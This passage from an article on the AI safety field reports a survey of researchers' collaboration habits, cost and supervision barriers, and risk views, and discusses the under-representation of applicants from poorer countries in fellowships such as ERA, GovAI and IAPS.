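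Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less than governance researchers or social scientists. The latter two groups didn't differ significantly from each other. This fits the suspicion that Transformer's criticism applies more to technical safety than to governance, at least for working habits.

On a scale from 0 to 4, governance researchers rated lack of time at 3.1 as a barrier to studying people, lack of funding at 2.6, and uncertainty about the methods at 1.9. Technical researchers rated uncertainty about the methods about the same, and social scientists rated it less than half as high. Four of the 17 interviewees worked on governance, and one of them, a manager at a non-profit, said the studies that AI policy needs don't exist yet.

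Cost explains part of the shortage. One interviewee put the price of a computational paper at under $1,000, while another had abandoned a study of people using AI that would have cost $300,000. Supervisors matter too. A doctoral student whose adviser only wanted better benchmark scores planned to fit in the social questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Bo and colleagues suggest adding tracks for this kind of research to the existing fellowships, which they think share the field's narrow choice of methods.

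The survey also asked about four risks: programmers losing skills, small languages dying out, biased decisions and human extinction. Governance researchers were more likely than technical researchers or social scientists to think these risks had already begun to materialise. This counts against the view that governance researchers care only about the distant future, though these 25 people are not the early community.

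The study has clear limits. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, which would attract people who like working across disciplines. Only two respondents worked in government. The researchers all do research on people themselves, so they had reason to find such work undervalued. They also did not record respondents' politics. Still, roughly half of the respondents had four years' experience or less, so the study covers many people who arrived after 2022, and the barriers it describes are current.

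### Applicants from poorer countries

Of the 93 experts, 85 worked in North America or Europe. The conference's location and the researchers' networks probably explain some of this, but Jehn and colleagues found the same concentration in publications on catastrophic risk.

An applicant from Africa who was trying to move into AI safety policy has described repeated rejections from fellowships and mentoring programmes, and great difficulty finding international jobs. The applicant suggested that selection might reward living in the right place as well as ability. The applicant asked for mentors who can help people from poorer countries with gaps in knowledge and contacts, entry-level or volunteer roles that don't require a long list of credentials, and work that people can do without moving, but not for lower standards. Someone else in the same discussion complained that career advice rarely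 helps people who have no mentors, savings or credentials, or who have a family to support.

One person's rejections can't show that a programme discriminates, since the most selective programmes reject more than nine in ten applicants. To check for discrimination, a programme would need to compare acceptance rates by country among applicants of similar ability. None of these programmes seems to have published that comparison.

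Several fellowships have removed some of the barriers to entry. ERA's ten-week fellowship in Cambridge, starting in January 2027, offers £10,000, travel costs, meals during working hours and help with visas, according to its *About the Fellowship*. An earlier ERA hiring document says it had supported more than 120 early-career researchers from over ten countries in five years, though those could all be rich countries. GovAI also sponsors visas, but only for its London fellows.

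Help with visas comes after selection, so it is no use to an applicant rejected because reviewers had never heard of her university or referees. Even with a visa, a fellow from Lagos would have to leave home for ten weeks or three months, then find an employer willing to sponsor a longer stay. The teaching is now open to almost anyone with an internet connection and enough English, but most of the paid places are still in a few expensive cities.

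Three of the 55 IAPS biographies mention Africa. Two of those fellows had worked on Africa for the British government, and the third had researched AI policy for the Central African Republic on a joint project with the US State Department. The biographies don't include where people grew up, so some fellows may well be African, but no biography lists a job with an African government, university or company. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and now trains people to make videos about AI safety, told Transformer that people making decisions without anyone like him in the room couldn't know how he felt. An institute that wants to know how an AI treaty would look from Nairobi could start by paying someone who already works there, which wouldn't require a visa.
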